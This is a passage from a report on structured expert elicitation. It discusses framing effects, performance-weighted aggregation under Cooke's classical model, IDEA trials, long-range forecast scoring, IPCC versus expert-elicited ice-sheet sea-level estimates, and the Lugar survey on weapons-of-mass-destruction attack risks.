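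Showing experts a baseline can affect their estimates, even when the baseline looks accurate. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and showed them a starting figure of 2%. The median answer was 18%. The starting figure has since been revised, and the report now uses 4.1%. It describes the forecast as about a fourfold rise, but the panel predicted a ninefold rise from the 2% they were shown. If the experts were thinking in multiples, they would have answered about 37% had they seen the corrected baseline.

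The first speaker influences the discussion in a similar way. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons leads to talk of treaties and inspections, while comparing it to electricity leads to talk of technical standards. Later speakers can reject the comparison, but doing so uses up their speaking time. Asking for private estimates before anyone speaks removes this influence, but not the influence of the title and background paper.

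### Does structure remove framing effects?

A structured format does not remove framing effects. The surveys with the largest known effects all used fixed questions and private answers. Private answers keep participants from influencing one another, but the wording of the question still influences each of them, and averaging can't cancel an error that the wording introduces into every answer.

Discussion has an advantage here because roundtable participants can object that "all occupations" is unclear or that the three scenarios leave something out, whereas survey respondents can only answer or skip the question. IDEA's discussion stage also allows such objections. But a panel can discuss only the framings that somebody notices, and Grace and colleagues found the gap between tasks and occupations by comparing answers to questions about each.

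Structure makes it possible to detect the problem. Readers caught the panel's reporting error because the institute had published its questions, so they could compare the wording with the claim. An outsider who suspects that a roundtable's title shaped its conclusions has nothing comparable to check. The organiser can't hold the same meeting again under another title, and the summary doesn't record what participants would have said without the background paper. Framing effects may be just as large in a survey, but an analyst can measure them easily.

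*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys. This is better evidence that survey researchers have looked for the problem than that surveys are more prone to it than meetings.

### Split wording

The most direct remedy is to split the panel at random between two wordings, as the surveys of AI researchers do, and to publish both results alongside any combined figure. If the two groups' estimates differ by 69 years, readers need to know about that gap more than they need the midpoint.

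When each half of a small panel sees a different wording, only large effects of the wording can be detected. If experts' answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of ten is 20 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 9 points. The wording would then have to shift answers by around 18 points to stand out from chance. With a panel of 339, a shift of a little over 4 points could be detected.

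A small panel can provide more information if each expert answers both versions of a question, with a delay so that people don't just repeat themselves. Comparing each expert's two answers removes the differences between people from the calculation. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used this design with 1,147 people in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. Participants answered the same forecasting questions in the first and fifth of seven surveys, giving probabilities in one and quantities in the other.

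A related safeguard is to ask separate questions about things that respondents might confuse. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on the prospect of conscious computers, asked participants for their own forecasts and for the median answer they expected from their peers. If the expert panel had asked for both, its answers about votes could still have been scored without being treated as the experts' own beliefs.

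### Reference events

Reference events can help people estimate small probabilities. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she revised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. The reference event raised her estimate, whereas the list in the public survey lowered estimates of extinction risk.

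One good revision doesn't show that using reference events works. Karger expects them to help on average but says researchers don't yet know whether they improve forecasts or merely anchor them. In early results from a few hundred people, some ways of asking about rare events produced more accurate answers than others.

An organiser can test the formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or bicycle accidents, and use whichever gives the most accurate answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identifies slow feedback on accuracy as a problem for existential risk forecasts, and this test avoids it. However, a format that works for lightning, which has a long statistical record, may not work for an event that has never happened. Karger suggests moving towards such events gradually, for example by asking for the chance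 that lightning will kill a random person in 50 years, when technology may have changed the odds.

The list of probabilities that panellists choose from needs testing. The organiser could give half the panel a list that stops at 1 in 10,000 and the other half one that goes down to 1 in 10 million. If each half's answers cluster at the bottom of its list, the panel has shown only that it thinks the risk is very small, and its estimate should not be used in a cost-benefit calculation.

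### Paired comparisons

Paired comparisons ask which of two events is more likely, so respondents don't have to use a probability scale. The public survey gives indirect evidence that such judgements are more stable than numerical estimates. Respondents rated extinction from any cause 2.5 times as likely as extinction from AI when they answered in percentages, and twice as likely when they answered as 1 in X. The probabilities were lower by a factor of more than half a million in the 1 in X format, but the ratio between them hardly changed.

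Asking participants to rank risks suits a body that has to set priorities or divide a fixed budget. An expert who can't say whether an AI-assisted attack on a power grid has a 1% or a 0.01% chance may still be confident that it is more likely than an AI-assisted pandemic. But a ranking can't show whether any of the risks justifies an expensive rule, because that depends on their absolute size. Comparing an AI risk with familiar events of known probability gives some idea of its size, but again raises the question of which events to choose.

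Karger also suggests that people's views on what to do may be more or less stable than their probability estimates, depending on how an organiser asks. A ministry could test this by asking half of a panel for a percentage and the other half for a 1-in-X figure, then asking everyone whether they would support a particular safeguard at a stated cost. If support is the same in both halves, the disagreement over the number matters less for that decision.

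## How well structured elicitations have matched outcomes

An estimate can be stable across different wordings and still be wrong, so checking its accuracy requires a known outcome. For most policy questions, the outcome comes too late to help, but every study that uses Cooke's classical model produces a record of scored answers to seed questions. Researchers have also scored IDEA groups on events that happened after the elicitation, and one team has scored political forecasts after 25 years.

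### Experts and panels in the classical model

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) collected 33 studies that clients such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency had commissioned since 2006. Panels of 4 to 21 experts answered 7 to 17 seed questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies and 530 experts.

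Most of these experts were poorly calibrated. About three-quarters had a calibration score below 0.05, and a perfectly calibrated expert would score that low only one time in twenty. In 7 of the first 33 studies, even the best expert on the panel scored below 0.05.

Panels did much better than their members. When the analyst averaged the experts' probabilities with equal weights, the panel's calibration score fell below 0.05 in only one of the 33 studies. The wide ranges that come from combining people who disagree offset much of their individual overconfidence. The way the analyst averages matters, though. Averaging the ends of the ranges instead, as the basic version of IDEA does, failed the same test in 18 of the 33 studies. (Hemming's account gives 18 as the number that passed, but Colson and Cooke give it as the number that failed.)

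Asking each expert for a range also improves the estimate when a body wants only one number. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. Averaging the experts' medians gave 533, but averaging their probabilities first and then taking the median gave a number close to 200. Across the 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging medians typically produced an error 46% larger than averaging probabilities first.

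### Testing performance weights on unseen questions

Colson and Cooke compared equal weights with performance weights by multiplying each panel's calibration score by its information score. Performance weights produced a higher combined score in all but one of the 33 studies, typically 3.4 times as high. But this was an in-sample test, which favours performance weights in the same way as the comparison in the Asian carp study.

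Cross-validation is fairer because it tests the weights on questions that weren't used to set them. If a study has ten seed questions, the analyst sets the weights using eight, scores the panel on the other two, and repeats this for all 45 ways of choosing the two. Performance weights did better on this test in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, 26 or more wins would happen about 0.1% of the time. The typical advantage shrank from 3.4 times in-sample to 1.4 times, so most of the in-sample lead came from testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. In the larger collection, performance weights did better in 42 of 49 studies.

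The remaining advantage came from narrower ranges, not better calibration. On the questions held back in the 49 studies, panels had an average calibration score of 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated panel would average 0.5. But in the 33 studies, information scores were about twice as high with performance weights, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% range. For example, a health ministry might get a forecast of 100 to 900 hospital cyberattacks next year with equal weights, and 300 to 700 with performance weights. The narrower range is more useful for setting a budget, but a ministry planning emergency capacity may prefer the wider one if it is slightly more likely to contain the actual number.

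In some studies, performance weights did worse than equal weights. In one, labelled San Diego, they did better in-sample but worse in cross-validation, however many questions the analysts held back. Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst who sees this pattern might use equal weights for that study. Analysts can run the cross-validation before reporting any results.

### IDEA on the Great Barrier Reef

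Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on events that had not yet happened. The 76 participants, in eight groups, estimated 14 quantities, including the commercial catch of coral trout, the discharge of a river and the number of days with water above 28°C. The groups made two rounds of estimates and discussed them by email for ten days in between. Eighteen people withdrew, leaving 58. Monitoring data later settled 13 of the 14 questions. The other, on turtle strandings, was dropped because the data collection method changed during the study.

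The groups improved slightly in the second round. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the truth for 77% of questions, up from 69% in the first round, a gain of one question out of 13. The ranges didn't get wider overall, so the gain didn't come from vaguer answers. The typical error of the groups' best estimates fell from 0.031 to 0.027 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect and 0.31 is the worst possible. Six groups became more accurate and two became less accurate.

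Individuals revised a median of three of their 13 best estimates. Of the 44 people who revised any, 36 became more accurate overall. This is some evidence against groupthink, since people who were merely conforming would not have been especially likely to improve. But the study had no control group, so part of the gain may have come from considering the questions a second time. Two questions turned out to be ambiguous, and the facilitator clarified them between rounds, whereas an ordinary survey would have left that confusion in the results.

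Participants nominated by their peers as non-experts may have been slightly less accurate and more overconfident than the nominated experts, but there were only six non-experts and 13 experts, and their scores overlapped too much to tell. The most accurate and best-calibrated participants had received no nominations. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge was meaningfully related to accuracy.

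The clearest difference was between men and women. The typical woman's ranges contained the true answer for 81% of questions and the typical man's for 61%, although women's ranges were also somewhat wider. Participants had nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts. That may only reflect who works in marine science, but an organiser who relied on nominations would have drawn mostly from the more overconfident group.

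Combining several people's estimates improved accuracy more than choosing among individuals. In the second round, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. Averaging the estimates of all 58 people did no better than the typical group of 5 to 9, which supports the usual advice that 5 to 12 people are enough.

### IDEA on geopolitical events

Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, compared IDEA's forecasts of geopolitical events with two stronger benchmarks, an equally weighted average of forecasts and a prediction market. IDEA did well against both. Weighting forecasters by their earlier performance, using Cooke's method, improved the group forecasts further.

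Some of these differences were not statistically significant, and Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect important effects. They treat the results as conjectures for further testing. Neither of the methods compared with IDEA was a free discussion, so the study also can't show how much better IDEA would be than a roundtable. The closest evidence on that is still Graefe and Armstrong's experiment with students.

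### The dispute over performance weights

The evidence for performance weights looked weaker before Colson and Cooke's work. They write that Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the advantage would hold on new questions, which he tested by holding back one seed question at a time. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage when they used the same approach on 28 studies, but not when they later used it on 40.

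Cooke replies that holding back one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one forecaster gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads five times in ten. They did equally well, so each gets half the weight and their combined forecast is 50%. Now hold back one of the tails. The remaining nine tosses include more heads than tails, so the first forecaster gets four-fifths of the weight and the combined chance of tails drops to 32%. The analyst then scores that forecast on the tail. Holding back a head causes the opposite shift, so the combined forecast always moves away from the result it is scored on.

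Justin Eggstaff and colleagues avoided relying on single questions by testing every possible way of dividing the seed questions in each study.

| Test | Questions held back | Studies | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | 14 | 9 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible number | 62 | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke | About a fifth | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues | About a fifth | 49 | 42 |

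The 49 studies in the last row include the 33 above them, so the rows are not four separate confirmations.

A second objection is that there are too few seed questions to identify the best experts reliably. In one study with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one calculation, and seven of them received all the weight in some calculations and none in others. Whoever writes the seed questions therefore has some influence over whose judgement counts, which creates a risk of capture.

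Colson and Cooke's data partly support Cooke's defence that a short test is enough to reveal large differences between experts. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Performance weights also had no larger advantage in cross-validation when studies used more seed questions. The advantage depended mostly on how well calibrated the best expert was, so weighting can't make up for a lack of good estimators on a panel.

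The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe raised a deeper objection in 2015. According to Rae and Alexander's summary in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017), they argued that seed questions mainly test skill at expressing uncertainty. Someone who knows little about a subject but is careful with probabilities may outscore an overconfident specialist, yet may not do better on the question the client cares about. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration rather than knowledge, and that he sees no reason why good calibration on the seed questions would not carry over.

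Cooke and colleagues later tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. For each study, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers to each seed question among imaginary experts, and repeated this 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration score was in the top 5% of the shuffled results in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas luck alone would put it there in two or three. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

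This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better calibrated than others, but it doesn't settle Bolger and Rowe's objection. The shuffling test and cross-validation both use only seed questions, so neither shows that the weights improve the answer to the real question. Analysts rarely get to check that answer.

Cooke, who invented the classical model, also co-wrote both of the large analyses, and the tests use the model's own scores. He answers critics by pointing to the data, which anyone can download. His response to Bolger and Rowe, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), criticises their evaluation for not using the data. Bolger and Rowe's rejoinder, *There is Data, and then there is Data*, argues that only experiments can determine whether weighting helps. Eggstaff's team, however, used a measure that the model isn't designed to optimise, the distance from the panel's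 median to the truth. Performance weights came closer in 74% of 75 million held-back predictions. The number of predictions overstates the amount of evidence, because they reuse the same 62 studies many times.

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, who use a different protocol, tested Cooke's scoring on the Reef data in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. Of the 58 participants who finished, 23 passed the 0.05 test. For the typical group, the combined score was 0.41 with equal weights and 0.50 to 0.60 with the best versions of performance weights. The calibration score was the same with both, and the gain again came from more informative ranges. This test was also in-sample, so it probably overstates even this modest gain. The researchers conclude that nobody can guarantee an improvement in advance, and they leave decision makers to judge whether the extra work is worth it.

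### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Seed questions and reef surveys give answers within months, but policymakers often ask about decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. The forecasters gave the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged the chance that various countries' borders would change. The forecasters answered privately and spent about a minute on each country. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

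Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than well-educated generalists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. In 1997, one forecaster singled out India, Pakistan and North Korea as the countries to worry about. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did in 2006.

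Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. They scored 0.097 and the other forecasters 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Errors on borders also grew about 2.5 times as fast as errors on proliferation as forecasts looked further ahead. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed for a bomb is better understood than the politics that move a border. If they are right, expertise should help more with the technical parts of a long-range risk than with how governments and the public will respond. But only 15 of the forecasters were proliferation specialists, and the researchers chose topics that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance. The results show that useful 25-year forecasts are possible on some subjects, but they don't show that such forecasts are common.

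The study is much less informative about rare events. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were instructed to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. Someone who thought a country had a 3% chance of going nuclear therefore gave the same answer as someone who thought it impossible. About 65% of all answers were zero.

Forecasts of nuclear war show that a single catastrophe can reverse a ranking of forecasters, while its absence hardly supports the ranking. A finer scale would not solve this problem. In 1997, proliferation specialists on average gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. But that outcome had an 89% chance of happening if the specialists were right and an 82% chance if the others were, so it favours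 the specialists' figure by odds of only about 1.09 to 1. If someone had used a nuclear weapon in combat in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better).

Tetlock and colleagues propose scoring forecasts of catastrophes with a logarithmic rule, which gives a heavier penalty than the Brier score for dismissing a disaster that then happens. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and it occurs, the first one's Brier score is only about a fifth worse (0.98 against 0.81), but their logarithmic penalty is twice as large (4.6 against 2.3). The logarithmic rule gives forecasters a stronger reason to take small risks seriously, but nobody can use it to determine which forecaster is right while the catastrophe hasn't happened.

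### The missing record for roundtables

Nobody has kept a comparable record for roundtables, whose summaries rarely contain probabilities to score. Their calibration is therefore mostly unknown, though not necessarily poor. Hemming and colleagues describe the informal methods common in environmental management as "largely untested", which is also true of most policy meetings.

If three-quarters of the specialists on professionally run panels fail a basic calibration test, the people invited to a roundtable are unlikely to do much better, and many of them will be overconfident. Averaging a panel's answers corrects much of this problem. A good discussion might do something similar, or it might only make people more confident in a shared mistake.

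The good record of structured elicitation comes from studies with carefully written questions and trained analysts. Cooke and colleagues advise against mailing a questionnaire to a long list of experts and hoping for enough replies, and they insist on distinguishing such surveys from structured expert judgement. A ministry that sends a quick online poll to a hundred AI researchers therefore can't cite the results of the 49 studies as evidence for its numbers.

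## Climate assessment and the ice sheet estimates

Climate scientists have used two methods to estimate how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, relies on teams of scientists who agree on a text. In 2018 a separate group of researchers put the question to 22 ice sheet specialists in a structured elicitation. Nobody will be able to check either estimate for decades, so the comparison is mainly useful for showing how each method handles a poorly understood danger.

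The IPCC follows a much more formal process than a roundtable. Its authors work from published research, and more than 2,500 expert reviewers commented on the fourth report. Hulme explains in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that scientists and government representatives agree on each summary for policymakers line by line. Dissenters may issue a minority report but rarely do. Roundtables usually lack these safeguards, so a weakness that persists in the IPCC despite them probably affects roundtables too. The comparison is imperfect because governments have more influence over the wording of an IPCC summary than most roundtable participants have over theirs.

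### The missing West Antarctic estimate

According to *Climate change prediction*, by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, a breakup of the West Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea level by 3 to 6 metres over centuries to millennia. In its third report (2001), the IPCC judged the ice sheet stable until 2100 and gave a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it might lose ice after that. In its fourth (2007), it gave no estimate for West Antarctica over either period.

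In *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) investigated the change by interviewing scientists and analysing IPCC documents. The main cause was new data showing that parts of the ice sheet were changing much faster than the models had simulated, so many specialists stopped trusting the models for projections over a few decades. The IPCC had also rearranged its chapters and recruited new writing teams, which made it harder for the authors to agree on what the data meant.

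Brysse and colleagues describe at least four options that the authors had:

- Use the existing models and explain their flaws.
- Make rough estimates by several simpler methods and publish them all.
- Publish a total that left out rapid ice loss, and call it a probable minimum.
- Add up the parts they could calculate, and assume that ice would keep flowing into the sea at about its recent rate.

The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report added up the contributions to sea level rise that could be calculated, which gave a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. The report noted that this range excluded rapid changes in ice flow, but O'Reilly and colleagues think many readers remembered the numbers and not the caveat.

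The authors didn't publish several rough estimates, partly because the research behind them was new and had not yet passed peer review. Excluding such research is sensible for a body that draws its authority from published science, but it kept relevant information from policymakers. Soon after the report appeared, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. In a structured elicitation, experts can use unpublished evidence in their private estimates.

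Groupthink doesn't explain the outcome well, because none of the people interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. O'Reilly (2009) reports in *Assessing Assessments* that many of those involved called the IPCC authors brave for leaving the ice sheets out, while others called it a serious error. The authors may well have been right not to claim an agreement that didn't exist. But they could have reported the disagreement, as other IPCC authors did for climate sensitivity, the amount of warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Those authors published the full range of conflicting estimates with their probabilities.

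*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued more generally that, because governments now accepted the basic science, they needed a full account of the uncertainty more than they needed consensus. An agreed number focuses policymakers on the expected outcome, so they overlook the extreme possibilities. Hulme suggests that expert elicitation would have been useful in this dispute because it makes disagreement explicit. Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, also blames overconfidence in the third report, and criticises the fourth report for not explaining clearly why the assessment had changed.

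### The 2018 elicitation

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, used Cooke's classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. Thirteen specialists attended a two-day workshop in Washington and nine attended another near London. The team chose people who had recently published on ice sheets. It invited nine others, of whom four couldn't attend and five didn't wish to.

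For Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, the experts separately estimated how much snow would accumulate, how much meltwater would run off the surface and how much ice would flow into the sea. They did this for two scenarios, in which warming levels off in 2100 at either 2°C or 5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Because the scenarios specified temperatures instead of emissions, the experts didn't have to guess how strongly the climate would respond to emissions.

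The participants discussed what the questions meant, then answered them alone. They also answered 16 seed questions from their field. On the second day they saw preliminary combined results and could revise their answers, but few did. Despite the discussion, one expert had defined the three processes differently from the questionnaire and another had misread the baseline, so the team discarded the affected answers.

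Eight experts, six from Washington and two from London, passed a calibration cut-off of 0.01 and received weight. The cut-off that scored best on the seed questions would have kept only two experts. The team used the lower cut-off so that both workshops were represented.

The experts also judged how likely extreme outcomes were to occur together. Suppose each of the three ice sheets has a 5% chance of a very large loss. The chance of all three is 1 in 8,000 if the losses are independent, but 1 in 20 if the same conditions would cause all three. Accounting for such links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) later analysed the links in more detail in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* and also found that they make very large sea-level rises more likely.

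The combined judgement was that ice sheets would add a median of 26 cm by 2100 with 2°C of warming, with a 90% range of 3 to 81 cm. With 5°C, the median was 51 cm and the range 7 to 178 cm. The team then added the other causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of warming water, which brought the total for 5°C to 1.11 metres, with a 90% range of 0.62 to 2.38 metres. The top of that range was more than twice the upper value in the IPCC's fifth report, 0.98 metres.

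The two workshops produced broadly similar estimates, and leaving out any one expert or seed question made little difference. Other choices by the analysts mattered more. In a trial based on nine experts' answers, weighting the experts equally gave an average ice sheet contribution of 62 cm for 3°C of warming, while weighting them by performance gave 34 cm. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* shows that estimates of Antarctica's contribution also depend considerably on the shape of the curve that analysts fit to the experts' percentiles, especially for extreme outcomes.

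The team also sent the trial's results to the participants before the workshops, which the guide to the IDEA protocol advises against. No one can tell whether the participants anchored on those results.

### "Likely" ranges and 90% ranges

The comparison with the fifth report uses upper limits that have different chances of being exceeded. For high emissions, the fifth report gave a "likely" rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* quotes the chapter's authors, who stressed that there was roughly a one-third chance of a rise outside this range. If that third is split evenly above and below the range, there is about a one-in-six chance that the rise will exceed 0.98 metres. Bamber and colleagues give a one-in-twenty chance that it will exceed 2.38 metres.

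The word "likely" reflects expert judgement. Slangen, Palmer and colleagues (2022) explain in *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* that, for its fifth report, the IPCC took a range covering 90% of the model results and treated it as covering only about two-thirds of the possible outcomes, to allow for errors that the models might share.

The estimates can be compared over matching ranges in two ways. The elicitation's two-thirds range for 5°C runs from 0.79 to 1.74 metres, so its upper end is about 1.8 times that of the IPCC's fifth report. Alternatively, if the fifth report's uncertainty follows a bell curve, its 90% range ends at about 1.15 metres, and the elicitation's 2.38 metres is about 2.1 times that. Both ratios are below the uncorrected 2.4, but the difference between the methods is still large. The bell curve is a rough assumption and probably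 understates the chance of very large rises.

### Do assessment panels lean towards caution?

Brysse and colleagues argue that the fourth report's treatment of ice sheets is part of a pattern they call "erring on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones, because they value restraint and expect more criticism for a false alarm than for a missed danger. A general fear of being wrong wouldn't produce this pattern, since an estimate can be wrong in either direction.

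In 1992, NASA scientists warned that severe ozone loss might occur over the Arctic that spring. A warm late winter prevented it, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman then said there would be no more press releases until the agency had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the ones in IPCC reports.

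Brysse and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger in groups writing assessments than in individuals. Concern about appearances can also affect who gets invited. *Discerning Experts*, a 2019 book that Oppenheimer co-wrote, compares assessments of acid rain, ozone loss and the West Antarctic ice sheet. Some organisers of ozone assessments left out leading researchers who had made political statements because they worried the results would look biased. One of those researchers, F. Sherwood Rowland, later shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on ozone.

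The evidence for a general bias is mixed. The IPCC's third report projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. The first report, however, projected too much warming and sea-level rise. On hurricanes, the IPCC was slightly more forceful than a separate group of ten experts. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only a small share of climate projections and that other explanations are possible. For instance, if a model leaves out a process that speeds up ice loss, its estimate will be too low even if the scientists are not being cautious.

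Later comparisons also weaken the general claim. Slangen and colleagues found that the fifth report's projections closely matched observed sea-level rise from 2007 to 2018. *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* (Plaisance, 2025) describes a similar result for the IPCC's mid-1990s projections after 30 years of satellite measurements. Particle.news' *Tulane Study Finds 1990s Sea-Level Forecasts Largely Match 30-Year Record* gives a projected rise of nearly 8 cm and an observed rise of about 9 cm, with the ice sheets' share projected more than 2 cm too low. The other parts of the projection must therefore have been about 1 cm too high in total, which hid some of the IPCC's underestimate for ice sheets, the part it understood least.

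Much of the case against consensus also comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Oppenheimer co-wrote *The Limits of Consensus*, O'Reilly's study, the paper on least drama and the 2018 elicitation. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but the four works don't independently confirm one another.

### The sixth report

In its sixth report, in 2021, the IPCC published the elicitation's results without endorsing them. The report's "likely" range included only processes that the authors could project with at least medium confidence. For only two scenarios, one with low emissions and one with very high emissions, the report added a "low confidence" range. This drew on the elicitation and on a model of marine ice cliff instability, the hypothesis that tall ice cliffs would collapse one after another once the floating ice in front of them had gone. The authors took the outer edges of the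 different methods' ranges rather than averaging the results or choosing between them.

| Estimate of total rise by 2100 with high emissions or 5°C of warming | Median (metres) | Two-thirds range (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth report | 0.7 | 0.52–0.98 |
| Bamber and colleagues | 1.11 | 0.79–1.74 |
| Sixth report, medium confidence | 0.81 | 0.68–1.05 |
| Sixth report, low confidence | 0.88 | 0.63–1.61 |

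The sixth report also cited the elicitation's 95th-percentile estimate of a 2.3-metre rise. It advised people with a low tolerance for risk, such as planners of coastal defences, to consider rises above the likely range. The fourth report's authors had rejected a similar option, which was to publish several estimates. A group that can't agree on how fast ice will melt may still agree that confidence is low and that the report should include the high estimates.

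### Ice sheet research since the elicitation

The experts' views had changed a lot since a similar elicitation in 2012. They expected the ice sheets to respond more strongly to a given amount of warming, and their ranges were wider. Bamber and colleagues attribute this partly to new research on ice cliff instability. Some scientists now doubt that this instability will matter this century. *Modeling ice cliff stability using a new Mohr-Coulomb-based phase field fracture model* (2025) cites a study which concluded that the West Antarctic ice sheet may not be vulnerable to ice cliff instability before 2100.

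If these doubts are justified, the experts' median would probably change little, because their median for Antarctica was already closer to a model without cliff collapse than to one with it. *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) identifies surface melting in Greenland as a dominant source of the experts' uncertainty about this century. The estimated chance of a rise above 2 metres is more likely to change, because Antarctica supplies about 70% of the ice sheets' contribution in the worst tenth of outcomes with 5°C of warming. A panel that met today might therefore give a lower figure for the worst case.

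Models can't yet replace expert judgement on this question. McCormack and Cressie (2025), in *Neural posterior inference with state-space models for calibrating ice sheet simulators*, report that the largest set of Antarctic simulations projects 0.20 to 0.53 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 under high emissions. They attribute most of this spread to differences between the models.

Evidence from the distant past is a better guide to the eventual rise in sea level than to its timing. *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025) notes that sea level was likely several metres higher than now roughly 120,000 years ago, when the world was only 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation. That supports the sixth report's view that the uncertainty about very high sea levels is over when, rather than whether, they will arrive.

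### Testing the estimates in 2050

Even the actual sea-level rise by 2100 may not show which method was better. A rise of 0.9 metres would fall inside the two-thirds ranges of both the fifth report and the elicitation. A rise of 1.2 metres would be above the fifth report's likely range, but the report allowed about a one-in-six chance of exceeding that range.

The first useful test will come in 2050. With 2°C of warming, the elicitation's two-thirds range for total sea level rise by that year is 22 to 40 cm, while the likely range in the IPCC's sixth report is 17 to 26 cm. The starting points differ slightly, but a rise of 18 cm would favour the IPCC's estimate, and 35 cm the elicitation's.

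According to the glaciologist Christopher Stokes, the ice sheets lose around 370 billion tonnes of ice a year, enough to raise sea level by about 1 mm, and their contribution has quadrupled since the 1990s. If losses stayed at this rate, the ice sheets would add about 5 cm between 2000 and 2050, the bottom of the experts' two-thirds range for 2°C. Losses would have to average about three times the current rate between now and 2050 to reach the experts' median of 10 cm. The median may therefore prove too high, although losses could plausibly accelerate further, given how much they have already grown.

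## Expert judgement of biological and weapons threats

Sea level in 2050 will help to show whose ice sheet estimates were better. Experts on attacks with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons rarely get such a test, because the attacks are so rare. In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, a US senator who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, sent 132 people a questionnaire about these risks, and 85 replied. Among them were former defence secretaries, diplomats and weapons inspectors. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, listed their names without revealing who had given which answer. They estimated the chance of four kinds of attack:

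| Kind of attack | Within 5 years: average | Within 5 years: median | Within 10 years: average | Within 10 years: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Biological | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Chemical | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% |
| Radiological ("dirty bomb") | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% |

For every kind of attack, the ten-year estimates ranged from 0 to 100%. Most of the averages are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates.

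### What happened after the Lugar survey

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, re-analysed the survey for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. None of the attacks had happened since 2005. (A sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013, but Western governments blamed the Syrian army, and Lugar's question was about terrorists.)

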